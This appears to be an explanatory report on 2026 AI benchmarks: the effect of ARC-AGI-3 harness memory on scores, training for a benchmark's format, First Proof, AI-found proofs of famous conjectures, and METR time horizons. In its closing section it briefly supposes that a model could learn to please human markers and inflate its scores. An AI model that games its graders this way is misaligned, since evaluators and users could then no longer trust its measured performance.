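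### What a model may remember between moves

From July 2026, the main argument about ARC-AGI-3 was over memory. How much a model remembers depends on the harness, the software that connects it to a game. ARC Prize's standard harness kept the model's written replies but discarded its private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long.

OpenAI objected to this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, so OpenAI was puzzled that the model did badly at simple games. OpenAI then let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) reports that the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much.

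Those scores don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI doesn't have the private games, so it presumably used the public ones, which are easier. Claude scored 30.2% on the private games with the standard harness.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness and with a "provider adapter", which lets a model use its developer's own memory features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% even at the setting with no extra reasoning.

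Many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two models had different harnesses. In a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Still, the paper's title overstates the harness's role. Similar memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, probably on easier games, so the newer model must have contributed a lot.

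The Decoder reports that Chollet considers general memory settings fair if they are open to all customers and the tester states the settings and cost. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark. Allowing memory settings seems right when comparing models with people, who can remember their earlier thinking, but it affects comparisons between companies. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the standard harness. With adapters, it led by only 2.5 points, scoring 100% to Gemini's 97.5%.

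With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, so by ARC Prize's measure it learned the games more efficiently than people. But that measure doesn't count thinking between moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it.

### Training for the format

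Keeping puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but a developer can still train for the format. The developer can have a model generate puzzles of the same type, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After the model has trained on millions of these puzzles, a secret puzzle may closely resemble one of them.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC data files represent each colour by a number, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. In its chain of thought, the model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is strong evidence that Google's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the model's score.

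Small specialised systems give another reason for caution. The Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score. This doesn't show that it reasons better than GPT-4o in general, because a system can evidently do fairly well on these puzzles without being able to do much else.

ARC Prize's annual competition also rewards systems that people build for the benchmark. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that used an open model and scored 87% on the public leaderboard. Several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another component revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many such design choices, so part of the score reflects the builder's ingenuity.

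A harness that helps a model on one game may not help it on another. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

ARC-AGI-3 has some protection against these problems. Its private games use mostly different mechanics from the 25 public ones, and the official ranking excludes harnesses made for the benchmark. Developers could still have trained models on games they made themselves after March, and no one can tell from the scores whether they did. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the scores here than on ARC-AGI-2, because a player has to discover each game's goal as well as its rules.

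GPT-6 Astra's notes also suggest that it figured out how the games worked. It invented a shorthand for each one, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but not proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### First Proof

Mathematicians have made a harder test, First Proof, from problems in their own research. The answers had not been published when the models tried the problems, so a model could not look them up or recall them. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the organisers were responding to AI companies' habit of using advanced mathematics as a benchmark, whether or not the problems matter to mathematicians.

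A pilot round in February 2026 had mixed results. The companies' internal systems did far better than the models they sold to the public, and outsiders could not see how those systems worked. So for the second round, the organisers accepted only publicly available models and set stricter rules. Three academic groups entered, but OpenAI was the only company to agree, so Claude and Gemini have no scores of their own.

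The second round had ten problems from many areas of mathematics. The organisers paid experts to meet at Harvard for two days and mark the answers. The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as a journal would when it accepts a paper with minor revisions. A few proofs were borderline, so the scores are ranges.

The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven of the ten problems, while ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The winning system was built around the same ChatGPT model, but it could query other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. Howlett credits this arrangement for the better score. It may well have helped, but a lead of about two problems could easily be luck.

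The graders also had to read a lot of nonsense. According to Howlett, the models were good at finding obscure papers and at trying familiar techniques repeatedly. In one case, a model carried out a strategy that the people who posed the problem had thought of but considered too tedious. Work of this kind is real mathematics, and it may depend as much on persistence as on insight.

First Proof's main advantage over a company's announcement is that it reports the failures, so readers know how many problems the successes are out of. The total is ten, which is too few for a precise success rate.

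### Three famous problems

By the end of 2026, models had also solved problems that no mathematician had solved. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof also covers the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns primes in regular sequences, such as those ending in 7.

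The proof was 17 million lines long in the formal language Lean, and would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line a second. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, then confirmed both results, along with a 76,000-line version.

In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what Claude can do with an expert than of what it would have done alone.

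Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The statement concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial as the table gets larger. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

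AI wrote both proofs, and both have versions in Lean. Models from two companies solved the same problem, so a single lucky success is unlikely to explain the results.

On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Under the conjecture, any space that can be continuously deformed into the four-dimensional sphere matches it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed exotic spheres that match the standard sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean has checked the main result.

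None of these three results came from Google. Gemini has done very well on new problems, such as those at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the games in ARC-AGI-3, but people had already solved those. Google's absence may partly reflect which problems each company chose to attempt.

### What a solved problem can and can't establish

Contamination, the main worry about GSM8K and similar tests, can't account for these results, because a model can't have memorised a proof that did not exist. With an obscure problem, the model might have found an answer in a paper the experts had missed, but that isn't credible for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on for more than 160 years.

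The models' training data certainly covered the techniques they used, but human mathematicians also learn techniques by reading about them. A proof of this length has to combine known ideas in an order that nobody had found before, and every step has to be right. A sceptic could call this recombination or pattern matching, but if so, pattern matching can do much of what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

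These proofs don't give a success rate, however. The announcements could be identical whether a company solved three of the five famous problems it tried (60%) or three of 1,000 (0.3%). Faisal reports ARC Prize's view that models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, which suggests the number of attempts could be large.

Even without the missing number, one checked proof is enough to show that a model can sometimes do research mathematics at the highest level. But a mathematician can't use that proof alone to estimate how likely the model is to solve the next problem, how much that would cost or how much expert help it would need.

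### Did benchmark scores foretell the proofs?

Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, gave some warning of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Models solved almost none of the benchmark in late 2024 but had nearly completed its hardest tier by September 2026, two months before the proof. The proof would have badly surprised anyone who had dismissed the scores as memorisation.

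FrontierMath scores were not a very specific warning. Quanta Magazine dates OpenAI's solution of another famous open problem to May 2026, when those scores were still rising, so they came with the early results rather than before them. Scores on nearly every other benchmark were rising too. No particular FrontierMath score meant that a model was ready to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and once models scored close to 100%, the test could not measure further improvement.

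The benchmark also did not predict which company would succeed first. OpenAI's model led on the hardest tier in September, but Anthropic had the first proofs of both the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Companies also use unreleased models, which may be more capable than the companies' public scores suggest.

In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at about the same time that an OpenAI model solved an open mathematical problem. The harness explains part of the difference. The games also test whether a player can discover the goal, while a mathematical conjecture comes with its goal stated. The low score on one unfamiliar task was therefore poor evidence that models could not reason well on another.

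### Tasks without an answer key

A program can check whether a model has succeeded at a game or a proof, but not at most other work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to describe progress on work rather than exams by using a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly in software, and the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder ones with checkable answers. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, but growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, so either progress has sped up or the harder tasks give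 lower figures.

A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace a person for 27 hours. If the model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. Real mistakes don't occur so evenly, but anyone who needs reliable work should expect a much shorter horizon.

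In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. Developers train reasoning models using programs that can mark each attempt, which would help to explain the gap. Nobody can write an equally reliable program to mark a business strategy or the choice of a research question. Chollet and colleagues similarly say that current models can reliably automate a task only if they have enough knowledge of the field and a way to verify the result.

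METR found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. This is consistent with the claim that the gap between these and easily scored tasks is growing, because performance on the easily scored ones could be rising faster. It's hard to tell how large the gap is because the marking of hard-to-score tasks is uncertain. If two experts disagree about whether a report is good, a better model may gain few points, and a model that has learned to please the markers may gain too many.

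None of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard it sets for employees, which fits the idea of a gap. The Riemann hypothesis was proved the same month. Mathematicians have to decide which conjectures are worth proving as well as prove them, but Lean can check only the proofs.

ARC Prize plans to test more open-ended problem-solving with ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require new ideas rather than known ones. To score them, the designers will need a way to recognise good ideas they had not thought of themselves.
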